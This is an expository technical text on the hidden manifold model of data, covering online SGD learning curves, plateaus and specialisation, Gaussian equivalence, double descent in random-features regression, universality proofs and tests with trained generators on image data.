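After a long time, $R$ is the average of $b^2\rho/\gamma(\rho)$. Its distance from the perfect value 1 is

$$E_0=1-R=\int p(\rho)\,\frac{\zeta\delta}{\zeta\delta+b^2\rho}\,d\rho .$$

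This is the smallest mean squared error a linear student can reach. In the Gaussian surrogate, the fraction under the integral is the part of a latent coordinate's variance that the whole input leaves unexplained. For the sign function, $\zeta=0.363$ and $b^2=0.637$, and the average at $\delta=0.01$ is 0.0057.

A student trained with a constant learning rate ends slightly above this value, because each new sample keeps pushing its weights around. The equation for $W$ gives the size of the effect. When $W$ stops changing, $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\lambda]=\eta h\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$. The final mean squared error $E=\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\lambda]-\mathbb{E}[\Delta\nu]$, and the last average is $R-1=-E_0$. Hence $E=\tfrac12\eta hE+E_0$, or

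$$E=\frac{E_0}{1-\eta h/2}.$$

The test error $\epsilon_g$ is half of $E$ because its definition includes a factor of ½. The formula diverges at $\eta h=2$, and training is unstable beyond that point. The table shows the results for $f=\mathrm{sign}$, where $h=1$.

| Feature matrix | $\delta$ | Eigenvalues $\rho$ | Relaxation rate divided by $\eta$ | $E_0$ | $E$ at $\eta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
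| random | 0.01 | 0.81–1.21 | 52–77 | 0.0057 | 0.0064 |
| random | 0.1 | 0.47–1.73 | 3.3–11 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| random | 1 | 0–4 | 0.36–2.9 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| orthogonal columns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

At $\delta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.2$, every mode has a relaxation time below $0.1N$ samples, or ten samples per latent dimension. At $\delta=1$, modes with eigenvalues near zero relax most slowly and have the highest final error. This error is close to 1, so the student learns almost nothing about the corresponding latent directions.

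Training also corrects for correlations within the feature matrix. A student whose weights are the teacher's weights mapped into the input space by $F$ has a correlation of 0.93 with the teacher at $\delta=0.1$, so its squared error is at least 0.14, more than twice the best linear student's 0.059.

In this linear case, the equation for $r$ involves only covariances, so it would hold even if the preactivations were not Gaussian. Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He (2023), in *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance*, proved limits of this kind for linear regression without assuming Gaussian data. They instead impose smoothness conditions on the moments of the inputs up to the eighth order, and their limiting equations are infinite-dimensional.

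### Plateau and specialisation

With nonlinear units, the equations need numerical integration. Goldt and colleagues compared the result with a single training run at $N=10{,}000$ and $D=100$, with $K=M=2$, error-function units, $\eta=0.2$ and a random Gaussian feature matrix. The student's initial weights were random with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the integration started from the overlaps measured in that run. The theoretical curves matched the run for the test error, the overlaps and the second-layer weights.

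Up to about $t=10$, or 100,000 samples, the error fell while all four overlaps $R^{km}$ stayed roughly equal, so each student unit resembled both teacher units about equally. The student then specialised. Its first unit became strongly correlated with one teacher unit and its second with the other, and the overlaps between the two student units decayed.

The equations have the same form for every student unit, which explains the first stage of training. Two student units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical. Units with tiny, slightly different random weights start out almost identical, and the difference between them has to grow before they can specialise in different parts of the task. Goldt and colleagues searched numerically for fixed points of the equations, starting from 1,000 random sets of overlaps. They found a symmetric, unspecialised solution, which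 is a saddle point, and a specialised one where training ends. The error hardly changes near the saddle, which produces a plateau in the learning curve.

At the saddle, a student with several units does no better than a student with one. For two orthogonal teacher units with $\tilde v^m=1$ and very small $\delta$, optimising the arcsine formulas for a single unit gives a test error of about 0.012. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.33, so the plateau comes after most of the error has gone, when only the curved part of the teacher's function is left to learn.

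The linear result also gives the error after specialisation, if the learning rate is small. Given the input, the Gaussian surrogate leaves each teacher preactivation uncertain, with variance $E_0$. Averaging $\mathrm{erf}(\nu/\sqrt2)$ over this uncertainty gives another error function of a weighted sum of the inputs, with slightly shorter weights. A specialised student with $K=M$ can therefore compute the best possible prediction exactly, and its test error for orthogonal teacher units is

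$$\epsilon_g=\frac M2\Big[\frac13-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{1-E_0}{2}\Big].$$

For $M=2$ and the sign function this is about 0.002 at $\delta=0.01$, so specialisation cuts the error more than fivefold.

Larger teachers show the same order of events. Goldt and colleagues trained students of increasing size on a hidden-manifold teacher with ten units. Every student's error first fell to that of the one-unit student, and the larger students then reached lower errors. Networks trained on images of digits and clothing behave similarly. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) studies this staged learning rigorously. It treats the constant and linear parts of the activation function first, then describes how the network learns the nonlinear parts. It shows that the equations for later stages must keep the terms for parts already learned.

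### What determines the final error

**Latent dimension.** For small $\delta$, Goldt and colleagues simplified the equations because $r^{km}(\rho)$ and $\sigma^{k\ell}(\rho)$ hardly depend on $\rho$ once training has converged. In the linear example, the final value is $r(\rho)=b\rho/(\zeta\delta+b^2\rho)$, and $\rho$ cancels when $\zeta\delta$ is negligible. For the sign function, $b\,r$ stays between 0.993 and 0.995 at $\delta=0.01$, but ranges from 0.73 to 0.95 at $\delta=0.2$. Goldt and colleagues judged the simplification valid up to about $\delta=0.2$. For $K=M$, it leaves seven ordinary differential equations, whatever the number of units.

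The final error rises with $\delta$. Using the sign function, $K=M=2$ and $\eta=0.2$, Goldt and colleagues trained students on manifolds with $D=25$, 50, 100 and 200, choosing $N$ to set $\delta$, and averaged over five runs. The measured errors approached the theoretical curve as $D$ grew. At small $\delta$, the measured and theoretical curves had different shapes. Goldt and colleagues attributed this difference to a finite-size effect in the teacher. Even when the teacher's two weight vectors are exactly orthogonal, weighting their components by the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ leaves a small overlap. When they assumed an overlap of $1/D$, the theoretical curves matched the experiments much better.

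For MNIST, the older estimate of $\delta$ (0.02) is well within the range where the simplification works, and the highest newer estimate (0.19) is at the edge of that range.

**Learning rate.** At $\delta=0.01$, the final error depends only weakly on $\eta$ for both $K=M=2$ and $K=M=6$. A higher rate mainly speeds up training, until it is so high that the weights grow without limit. In the classic setup with Gaussian noise added to the labels, the final error is proportional to $\eta$. The linear formula explains both results. The learning rate adds $E-E_0$ to the error, and this part is proportional to $\eta$ for small $\eta$. In the classic setup it is the whole test error, which excludes the label noise. In the hidden manifold model the error also includes $E_0$, which remains at any learning rate. Raising $\eta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore increases the linear student's final error by only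 20%.

**Number of student units.** When the student has fewer units than the teacher ($K < M$), each added unit improves it by specialising to a teacher unit that no other student unit had matched. When $K$ exceeds $M$, several student units specialise to the same teacher unit. In runs with $M=2$ and $K=6$, every student unit specialised to exactly one teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues put this pattern into the equations, spreading the student units evenly over the teacher units, and predicted a small gain from extra units. Experiments with $D=50$, 100 and 200 approached the prediction as $D$ increased.

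The gain is larger when the teacher acts on the input itself. The formula for the specialised student suggests an explanation. With a small learning rate, a student with $K=M$ already makes the best prediction that the Gaussian surrogate allows, so more copies of a teacher unit can only average out the fluctuations that the learning rate causes.

The equations depend on the feature matrix $F$ only through the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ and the teacher's components along its eigenvectors. Goldt and colleagues tested a Hadamard matrix at $N=D=1{,}023$ with the sign function, and the theory matched a single run as well as it did for a random matrix. The student trained on Hadamard features ended with a slightly lower error than the one trained on random features.

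In the linear example, orthogonal columns of $F$ give a lower error because they make all eigenvalues of $\Omega$ equal to 1. The error of a mode, $\zeta\delta/(\zeta\delta+b^2\rho)$, is a convex function of $\rho$, so any spread of eigenvalues around the same average raises the mean error. At $\delta=1$, the mean error is 0.36 for orthogonal columns and 0.52 for random ones.

### Limits of the method, and what has been proved since

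The derivation requires fresh samples, which real training usually does not provide, and a number of hidden units that stays fixed while $N$ grows.

Goldt and colleagues found the specialised fixed point by assuming a symmetric form for the overlaps. Nobody has proved that the equations lead to it from random initial weights, so the predicted final error relies on comparison with simulations for support.

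The step from random updates to deterministic equations is better justified. Proofs usually split each one-step change in the order parameters into an average drift, a random part with mean zero, and a negligible remainder. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) uses a convergence theorem of this type and notes that its proof still works when the number of order parameters grows, which allows wider hidden layers.

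Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023), in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, proved such a result for Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates. They follow one small matrix of overlaps for each eigenvalue of the input covariance. The true overlaps differ from the solution by at most $N^{-\varepsilon}$, for some $\varepsilon>0$, over a number of steps proportional to $N$, as long as the weights stay bounded. This holds with probability tending to 1 very quickly.

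The Gaussian surrogate of the hidden manifold model fits this framework if the second-layer weights are fixed and the activation is smooth. Each teacher preactivation is a weighted sum of the surrogate inputs plus independent Gaussian noise, and the theorem allows such noise inside the teacher's activation function. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues also showed that the largest learning rate at which the student's weights keep approaching the teacher's depends on the average eigenvalue of the covariance, not the largest. The limit in the linear example, $\eta h=2$, likewise depends only on $h$, the average variance of an input coordinate.

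The remaining step is to replace the surrogate with the actual, non-Gaussian inputs. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, did this for inputs with independent coordinates. If the coordinates have the same mean and variance as Gaussian ones and enough finite moments, the overlaps follow the same differential equations as for Gaussian inputs. The result also covers mixtures of several such distributions with different centres. The initial weights and the teacher's weights must be spread out, so that no coordinate carries much more than its share.

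Most of the proof shows that training keeps the weights spread out, so each preactivation remains a sum of many small independent terms and the central limit theorem applies at every step. This proves the online part of the deep Gaussian equivalence conjecture for data of this kind, up to a small multiple of $N\log N$ steps, provided that the weights stay bounded.

The condition on the weights is necessary. In phase retrieval, where the student has to recover a vector from the squares of its products with the inputs, Gheissari and Jagannath found that initial weights concentrated on a few coordinates follow different equations from the Gaussian ones. Their proof also requires the input coordinates to be independent, so it does not cover hidden-manifold inputs. They call removing this assumption an important open question. For the hidden manifold model, the equations therefore still depend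 on assuming that the weights stay balanced throughout training, and simulations support this assumption.

Deterministic equations also give little information about how long a student stays near a fixed point, because the drift vanishes there and small fluctuations decide the outcome. Random initial weights typically lie within about $1/\sqrt N$ of an unstable fixed point, and in some problems escaping from it takes on the order of $N\log N$ samples. Gheissari and Jagannath proved that the fluctuations near a fixed point can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs, because the central limit theorem's error of order $1/\sqrt N$, negligible elsewhere, is as large as the fluctuations there. Their counterexample needs inputs with a nonzero third moment, so it doesn't apply to inputs that are 1 or −1 with equal probability.

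*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) describes these fluctuations for a single-layer student. Near a fixed point, the rescaled overlap with the teacher behaves like a particle subject to random kicks and a steady force that pulls it back or pushes it away. The direction of the force depends on the information exponent, which is the degree of the lowest-degree non-constant Hermite polynomial in the expansion of the teacher's function. If the exponent is at least three, the force pulls the student back to the uninformative point. If it is two, the force can act in either direction, and in phase retrieval the direction depends on the learning rate and the noise level.

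## Full-batch learning with fixed features

The equations for online learning assume that every sample is new, whereas most training reuses a fixed data set. The simplest student for studying this case has a single linear unit and predicts either its preactivation $\lambda$ (regression) or the sign of $\lambda$ (classification). Gerace and colleagues fitted such a student to hidden-manifold data by empirical risk minimisation, with the objective

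$$\sum_{\mu=1}^P\ell(y_\mu,\lambda_\mu)+\frac\tau2|w|^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one sample and $\tau\ge0$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The square loss $\frac12(y-\lambda)^2$ gives ridge regression, and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\lambda})$, with labels $\pm1$, gives logistic regression.

### The generator as a layer of random features

The generator formula $x=f(Fc/\sqrt D)$ also describes the first layer of a two-layer network, where $c$ is the raw data, $F$ contains the first-layer weights, $f$ is the activation function and $x$ contains the outputs of the $N$ hidden units. The first layer keeps its random initial weights, and training changes only the output weights $w$. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed this random features model as a fast approximation to kernel regression, which predicts labels from similarities between data points. As the number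 of features grows, the fit approaches that of kernel regression.

In the random features model, a label that depends on $c$ is natural because it is a function of the raw data. $N$ is the number of trainable weights, and one fixes $P/D$ and studies what happens as the model gets larger. In the hidden manifold model, $N$ is instead the input size, and one usually fixes $D/N$ and studies how the error falls as $P$ grows.

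### Why the theorem for fixed weights is not enough

Fitted weights depend on every training sample, so the Gaussian equivalence theorem applies to them only on test samples. For example, if the inputs are exactly Gaussian and $P=2N$, least squares without a penalty has a mean squared error of half the label noise variance on the training set and twice that variance on test samples.

Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the preactivations on training samples generally do not tend to a Gaussian distribution when $N$ and $P$ grow in proportion, even if the inputs are Gaussian, so a proof cannot work by showing that the training preactivations are Gaussian.

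Test samples raise a second difficulty, because the theorem compares the preactivations of a single weight vector on real and surrogate inputs, while training on the two data sets produces two different weight vectors. One has to show that both vectors have the same overlaps $Q$ and $R$, which Hu and Lu did in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*.

### The formula for the test error

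Gerace and colleagues first derived the test error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They defined a probability distribution over weights, proportional to $e^{-\beta\cdot\text{loss}}$, that concentrates on the minimiser as $\beta$ grows. The test error can be obtained from the average of $\log Z$ over training sets, where $Z$ is the distribution's normalising constant, but this average is hard to compute. The replica method instead averages $Z^r$ for whole numbers $r$, which amounts to studying $r$ copies of the student on the same training set, and extrapolates to $r=0$. The average of $Z^r$ involves the preactivations of the teacher and the $r$ copies, and Gaussian equivalence gives their joint distribution, provided that all the copies satisfy the balance condition.

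For a teacher with one unit, the limiting test errors are

$$\mathbb{E}(\nu-\lambda)^2=T+Q-2R\quad\text{(regression)},\qquad \frac1\pi\arccos\frac{R}{\sqrt{QT}}\quad\text{(classification)}.$$

The first expression is the mean squared error, which is twice $\epsilon_g$. The second is the fraction of test samples the student misclassifies, and it depends only on the correlation between the two preactivations. A correlation of 0.9 gives an error of 14%. The formulas hold for any loss, so ridge and logistic regression differ only in the values of $Q$ and $R$.

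A set of fixed-point equations determines these values. They contain $R$, the two overlaps $W$ and $L$ that make up $Q$, and a number $V$ that measures how easily the weights give way to a single sample. Suppose that a student trained without a certain sample would assign it the preactivation $\omega$. Including the sample moves the preactivation to the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\ell(y,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}.$$

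For the square loss, this value is $(\omega+Vy)/(1+V)$, a weighted average of the old prediction and the label. The training error is therefore the test error divided by $(1+V)^2$. Labels of 1 and −1 pull the training preactivations towards two separate values, which makes their distribution non-Gaussian.

The equations average these shifts over the Gaussian distribution of $\omega$ and $\nu$. The averages and the eigenvalues of $\Omega=F^\top F/N$ then determine new values of $W$, $L$, $R$ and $V$, and one repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

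### Ridge regression worked out

For the square loss, a linear teacher with $T=1$ and $D\le N$, the equations reduce to one unknown $s$, which acts as an effective penalty. The folding function has mean zero, and $\zeta=h-b^2$ as before. The covariance matrix of the surrogate inputs has $D$ eigenvalues of the form $\zeta+b^2\rho/\delta$, one for each eigenvalue $\rho$ of $\Omega$, and $N-D$ eigenvalues equal to $\zeta$. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$ denote all of them and $\alpha=P/N$, then $s$ solves

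$$\tau=s\Big(\alpha-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+s}\Big),$$

and the overlap with the teacher is

$$R=\int p(\rho)\,\frac{b^2\rho}{b^2\rho+\delta(\zeta+s)}\,d\rho .$$

This is the final value of $R$ in online learning with $\zeta+s$ in place of $\zeta$. The mean squared error on test samples is

$$E=\frac{B(s)}{1-\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_j\big(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+s}\big)^2},$$

where $B(s)$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data and the penalty $s|w|^2/N$ added to the mean squared error.

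Without a penalty and with more samples than weights, $s=0$ and the formula becomes

$$E=E_0\,\frac{P}{P-N},$$

where $E_0$ is the smallest error of any linear student. The table shows the result for the sign function, $\delta=0.1$ and a feature matrix with orthogonal columns, for which $E_0=0.054$. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| $P/N$ | Training error, no penalty | Test error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty |
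|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.097 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.077 |
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.057 |

More data can thus make an unpenalised student worse. At $P=N$, a penalty of about $\tau=0.37$ removes the problem.

### The peak near interpolation

A student interpolates when it fits its training set exactly. With the square loss, this first becomes possible when the number of features $N$ equals the number of samples $P$, so that the linear system has as many unknowns as equations. Only one set of weights then fits every label, and these weights are often very large, which makes the test error peak. With more features than samples, solutions with small weights exist, and the test error falls again. This peak followed by a second fall is called double descent.

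With the logistic loss, the peak occurs where the two classes become linearly separable. The loss can then approach zero, because lengthening the weight vector of a separating hyperplane reduces the loss on every sample. For random points with random labels, Thomas Cover's result puts this threshold at $P=2N$. Gerace and colleagues found that the threshold approaches this value when $P/D$ is small. At larger $P/D$, the labels are correlated with the inputs, which makes the classes easier to separate. The peak therefore lies at $N/P=1/2$ or below, whereas the square loss has its peak at $N/P=1$ for the same labels.

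With the sign function, random Gaussian features and $P/D=3$, the logistic loss gave the lower test error except near its own peak. With the best penalty and very many features, the classification errors levelled off at about 0.16 for the logistic loss and 0.17 for the square loss, so the choice of loss mattered far less than avoiding the peak.

Under the hidden-manifold interpretation, the curves are similar as $P$ grows. For $\delta=0.1$, $f=\mathrm{erf}$ and the square loss with the best penalty, the classification error approached 0.0325. Calculating by hand from the formulas gives the same value. With unlimited samples, the correlation with the teacher is $\sqrt{1-E_0}$, where $E_0$ is about 0.0104 for this folding function. Gerace and colleagues also found fairly low errors with fewer samples than weights, provided $P$ was roughly $D$ or larger, so even a linear classifier benefits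 from a low latent dimension.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, had already used random matrix theory to prove a formula for the test error of ridge regression. They assumed that the raw data and the rows of $F$ are uniformly distributed on a sphere, and they allowed the label to include noise and a nonlinear function of the raw data. The replica result of Gerace and colleagues agrees with their formula where the two overlap. Mei and Montanari also proved that a Gaussian surrogate has the same test error.

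They split the error into a variance, which comes from the label noise, and a bias, which remains when the labels have no noise. In ordinary linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs, only the variance diverges at the peak. In the random features model both diverge, so the error peaks even without label noise. The formula for $E$ suggests that this happens because a linear student cannot predict the fraction $E_0$ of the label's variance from the features, and least squares fits this part as if it were noise.

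In the proportional limit, a student with fixed random features can learn only the linear part of the teacher's function, so the nonlinear part of the label also acts like noise. Mei and Montanari compared three labels, each with a linear part $c_1$ and a remainder of variance 0.5. The remainder was pure noise in the first, $(c_1^2-1)/2$ in the second and $c_1c_2/\sqrt2$ in the third. With rectified linear units, $D=100$ and $P=300$, the three test error curves nearly coincided.

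With the best penalty at each size, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily as $N$ grew. Mei and Montanari also found that a penalty does not always help very wide models. If the variance of the linear part of the label, divided by the variance of the remainder and the noise, exceeds a threshold, the best penalty is zero. Their expression for the threshold simplifies to

$$\frac{b^2}{h-a^2-b^2},$$

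which is 2.75 for the rectified linear unit. The reason is that the noise term in the surrogate already acts as a penalty. When the labels are clean enough, this built-in penalty is stronger than the best one, and adding to it only does harm.

### Random and orthogonal features

The asymptotic error depends on the feature matrix only through its eigenvalues. A random orthogonal matrix, a Hadamard matrix and a discrete cosine transform therefore give the same learning curve if their scales match. Gerace and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of ridge and logistic regression with the deterministic matrices at $D=256$ and $P/D=2$.

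Orthogonal features always gave a lower error than independent Gaussian ones and needed fewer features to get close to the kernel limit. They also made the classes separable with fewer features, which moved the peak of the logistic loss to a smaller $N$. For ridge regression without a penalty and with $P>N$, the error is $E_0$ times a factor that does not depend on $F$, so the ratio of the errors for the two kinds of features is the same as for the best linear student with unlimited data. For the sign function, orthogonal features lower the error by about 9% at $\delta=0.1$ and 30% at $\delta=1$.

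### Replacing the samples one at a time

Hu and Lu proved the equivalence for general convex losses by adapting Lindeberg's method for proving the central limit theorem. They replace whole training samples one at a time, whereas the proof of the Gaussian equivalence theorem replaces the coordinates of a single input. Let $\Phi_k$ be the minimum of the penalised loss when the first $k$ samples are Gaussian surrogates and the other $P-k$ are original inputs. They aim to show that $\Phi_0/N$ and $\Phi_P/N$ have the same limit. The replacement takes $P$ steps, and $P$ is proportional to $N$, so each step may change the average of $\Phi_k/N$ by only slightly more than $N^{-3/2}$.

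The problems $k-1$ and $k$ differ only in sample $k$, and Hu and Lu compare both with the problem that omits it. One step of the argument runs as follows:

1. The weights that solve the reduced problem are independent of sample $k$, so the central limit argument applies to their preactivation $\omega$ on that sample.
2. Adding the sample raises the minimum loss by approximately $\min_z\big[\ell(y,z)+(z-\omega)^2/(2\gamma)\big]$. The number $\gamma$ is nearly the same for the original input and its surrogate, and it plays the part of $V$ in the replica formula.
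3. The increase is then a function of $\omega$ and the teacher's preactivation $\nu$. Its average differs between the two kinds of input by about $1/\sqrt N$, up to powers of $\log N$.
4. Dividing by $N$ gives the required $N^{-3/2}$.

This argument compares only the minimum losses. To extend it to the test error, Hu and Lu add small multiples of the student's variance $Q$ and the overlap $R$ to the loss. The derivative of the minimum with respect to each multiple equals the corresponding quantity, $Q$ or $R$, at the minimiser. Since the minima agree for all small multiples, $Q$ and $R$ agree too, provided that the limiting minimum for the surrogate is differentiable.

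The theorem requires a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, a Gaussian feature matrix and an odd folding function with three bounded derivatives. These conditions allow $\tanh$ but exclude the sign function and the rectified linear unit. Simulations with the rectified linear unit at $D=200$ and $P=600$ still agreed closely with the surrogate. Dhifallah and Lu had already proved the replica predictions for the surrogate with convex losses. Their result and the universality theorem together make the formula of Gerace and colleagues rigorous for random Gaussian features under these conditions.

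### The directions that fitted weights may take

Step 1 works only if the reduced problem's solution has a Gaussian preactivation on a fresh input, so Hu and Lu need the weights to be spread out. They prove that the largest fitted weight typically grows no faster than a power of $\log N$, while the norm of the weight vector is of order $\sqrt N$.

Montanari and Saeed generalized this requirement. They call a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the preactivation on a fresh input approaches a Gaussian uniformly over the set. If training is restricted to weights in such a set, and the teacher's weights also lie in it, the minimum training loss has the same limit for the original inputs and for Gaussian ones. For random features, a set qualifies if the largest weight in each vector is smaller than the vector's length by a factor that grows as a power of $N$.

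Gaussian equivalence can fail if the weights are not restricted to the domain of Gaussianity. For example, if the inputs are 1 or −1 and the loss is lowest when the preactivations take exactly those values, the minimiser puts all its weight on one coordinate and reaches a lower loss than is possible with Gaussian inputs. When training does not constrain the weights, a separate proof is needed that the minimiser lies in this domain.

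The theorem covers non-convex losses, students with any fixed number of units, and the features that arise from linearising a two-layer network around its initial weights. Instead of swapping samples, Saeed and Montanari mix the two data sets in the proportions $\sin t$ and $\cos t$ and move $t$ gradually from 0 to $\pi/2$. Hu and Lu's argument requires strong convexity because it tracks how the minimiser moves. A non-convex loss may have several distant minima, so Saeed and Montanari replace the minimum with a smooth approximation and control only its value.

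Their basic setting computes labels from the features $x$. To let the label depend on the latent vector $c$, they append $c$ to the features and constrain the student's weights on those extra coordinates to be zero. This extension covers the hidden manifold model.

Universality of the test error requires further assumptions. For models large enough to interpolate, Saeed and Montanari prove that, under a continuity condition, the smallest test error among weight vectors that nearly fit the data is the same for the original inputs and the surrogate. The result does not determine which of these weight vectors a training algorithm finds. For a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, the minimiser's test error is universal if the surrogate's training and test errors converge.

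They also tested a non-convex case, in which the student applies $\tanh$ to its preactivation before the square loss. With 200 samples and latent dimensions of 30 and 100 for the two kinds of features, the training and test errors, averaged over 100 runs, matched the surrogate's. The fitted weights met the conditions for a domain of Gaussianity, although training did not enforce these conditions.

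### Three senses of universality

"Universality" has several meanings in this literature. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three:

- **Performance universality:** the test error has the same limit if Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replace the original ones.
- **Score universality:** the preactivation of the fitted student on a fresh sample, which they call the score, becomes Gaussian.
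- **Minimiser universality:** the fitted weight vector itself behaves like a Gaussian vector when the training set varies at random.

The Gaussian equivalence property for fitted weights implies score universality. Hu and Lu use Gaussian scores to obtain performance universality, as do Saeed and Montanari. Yaakoubi and colleagues object that the domain-of-Gaussianity condition nearly assumes the central limit theorem for the fitted weights.

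Performance universality does not always require Gaussian scores. Yaakoubi and colleagues fitted a linear student to 50 samples with 30 independent coordinates, each with a two-peaked distribution. With the square loss, the scores were visibly non-Gaussian, yet the Gaussian surrogate predicted the test error. When they mixed the absolute error $|y-\lambda|$ into the loss, the prediction failed. For fixed weights, the mean squared error depends only on means and covariances, while the mean absolute error depends on the whole distribution. Agreement for ridge regression is therefore weak evidence that preactivations are Gaussian, and logistic regression is a more demanding test.

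Yaakoubi and colleagues also derived the source of non-Gaussian scores. They split the fitted weights into their average over training sets and a fluctuation around it. The fluctuation adds an independent Gaussian term to the score, so the score is Gaussian exactly when the average weights produce a Gaussian preactivation. The derivation assumes minimiser universality and a conjectured extension of a comparison theorem for Gaussian data. In the hidden manifold model with random features, the average weights of a ridge student are the teacher's weights mapped into the input space by $F$, with a correction for correlations. These weights are spread over all $N$ coordinates, so the criterion predicts Gaussian scores.

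## Tests on images and trained generators

The theory so far concerns data generated by a formula. Its relevance to real images depends on whether networks trained on hidden-manifold data behave like networks trained on photographs, and on whether a Gaussian surrogate predicts the actual error on images. These questions are separate because networks could go through the same stages of learning on both kinds of data even if the preactivations on photographs were far from Gaussian, and a surrogate with measured covariances could predict the error on images that look nothing like hidden-manifold inputs.

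### Students of increasing width

On hidden-manifold data, students of every width at first follow the same error curve as the one-unit student, and the wider students' curves separate from it after a plateau. Goldt and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. Their hidden-manifold task had $D=25$, $\delta=0.05$ and a teacher with ten units, each with second-layer weight 1/10. On MNIST, the students learned to classify digits as odd or even in batches of 32 images, and Goldt and colleagues averaged the error over ten runs.

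A short calculation shows that much of the learning in the synthetic task happens on the shared curve. If the ten teacher units are orthogonal, a student that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.0167. The best student with one hidden unit has a test error of about 0.00075, even if it receives the latent vector directly. An average of ten error functions is so nearly linear that one unit removes about 95% of the test error, and further units can only reduce the remaining 5%.

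Goldt and colleagues found the same order of events on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR10. They split the ten classes of each dataset into two arbitrary groups of five. On CIFAR10, where the students had to separate aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the other classes, the test error began to rise again after several passes through the data. This is a sign of overfitting, which cannot occur in online learning because every sample is new. Students with rectified linear units also progressed from simple to more complex functions, but their runs differed much more. Some stayed in poor solutions for a long time, so Goldt and colleagues showed individual runs instead of averages.

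These experiments only weakly support the hidden manifold model in particular. The classic setup with independent Gaussian inputs also produces a plateau followed by specialisation, so the agreement with MNIST does not depend on the manifold.

### Easy and hard examples

The experiment with 100 networks trained for a single pass does distinguish the two kinds of inputs, since only structured inputs produced examples that were consistently easy or hard. Arpit and colleagues had first run this experiment on CIFAR10. If each network were right about a random 40% of the images, the number of networks that classified a given image correctly would average 40, with a standard deviation of about 5, and almost no image would be classified correctly by all the networks or by none. On CIFAR10, many images were at or near these extremes.

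Goldt and colleagues reproduced this result to compare it with their synthetic data sets, which also had ten classes. The teacher had 8,192 hidden units, twice as many as the students, and ten outputs, the largest of which determined the class. Because the teacher was larger, no student could fit any of the synthetic data sets perfectly. The Gaussian data set still had no easy examples, so a rule that the student cannot fully represent is not enough to create them.

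Shuffling the labels also removed the extremes of easy and hard examples for CIFAR10 images. The curves for these images, Gaussian inputs and structured inputs then seemed to coincide, once Goldt and colleagues allowed for differences in training accuracy. Because a teacher acting on $x$ also produces easy and hard examples, the experiment supports the model's way of generating inputs more than its way of generating labels. Goldt and colleagues did not find a criterion that predicts which examples are easy.

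### Deep generators

The tests of the surrogate's numerical predictions come mostly from the paper on generative models, where Goldt and colleagues replaced the single-layer generator with deep networks. For online learning, each test had three steps:

1. Draw many latent vectors, generate the inputs, and estimate the covariances $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_ic_r]$.
2. Integrate the equations for the order parameters with these covariances. There are no parameters to fit.
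3. Train a student once by stochastic gradient descent and compare its test error, overlaps and second-layer weights with the solution.

All the runs used two student units, two teacher units, error-function activations and $\eta=0.2$.

| Generator | $D$ | $N$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, random weights, sign function | 800 | 8,000 | very good agreement |
| Five-layer convolutional network, random weights | 100 | 3,072 | very good agreement |
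| The same type of network, trained on CIFAR10 | 100 | 3,072 | test error and second-layer weights agree; overlaps deviate after about $100N$ steps |
| Normalising flow with about 6.3 million parameters, trained on CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 3,072 | very good agreement |

The equation for the second-layer weights tests the Gaussian equivalence property because it contains averages such as $\mathbb{E}[g(\lambda)^2]$, whose closed forms assume Gaussian preactivations. If $\lambda$ has variance 1, this average is 0.33 for a Gaussian, about 0.39 for a uniform distribution and 0.47 for a variable that is 1 or −1. A strongly non-Gaussian preactivation would therefore change the predicted learning curve, but a slightly non-Gaussian one might go unnoticed.

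Goldt and colleagues attributed the deviations in the trained convolutional generator's overlaps to its small latent dimension, since a teacher with only 100 inputs would cause deviations even with independent Gaussian data. The flow's latent dimension is about 30 times larger, and its close agreement with the theory supports this explanation. However, the convolutional generator with random weights had the same latent dimension as the trained one and agreed very well, so latent dimension may not fully explain the deviations. The largest eigenvalue of the trained generator's input covariance is about ten times that of the random generators, and this difference in correlations may also contribute.

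One generator was built to have strong correlations. It has two layers with $D=N=5{,}000$ and the sign function after each, and the weight matrix of the second layer is the inverse of the first. Its largest covariance eigenvalue, which is the variance along the dominant direction, is about ten times larger again. In every run, the student's weight vectors grew exponentially during much of the training while its second-layer weights went to zero. Goldt and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

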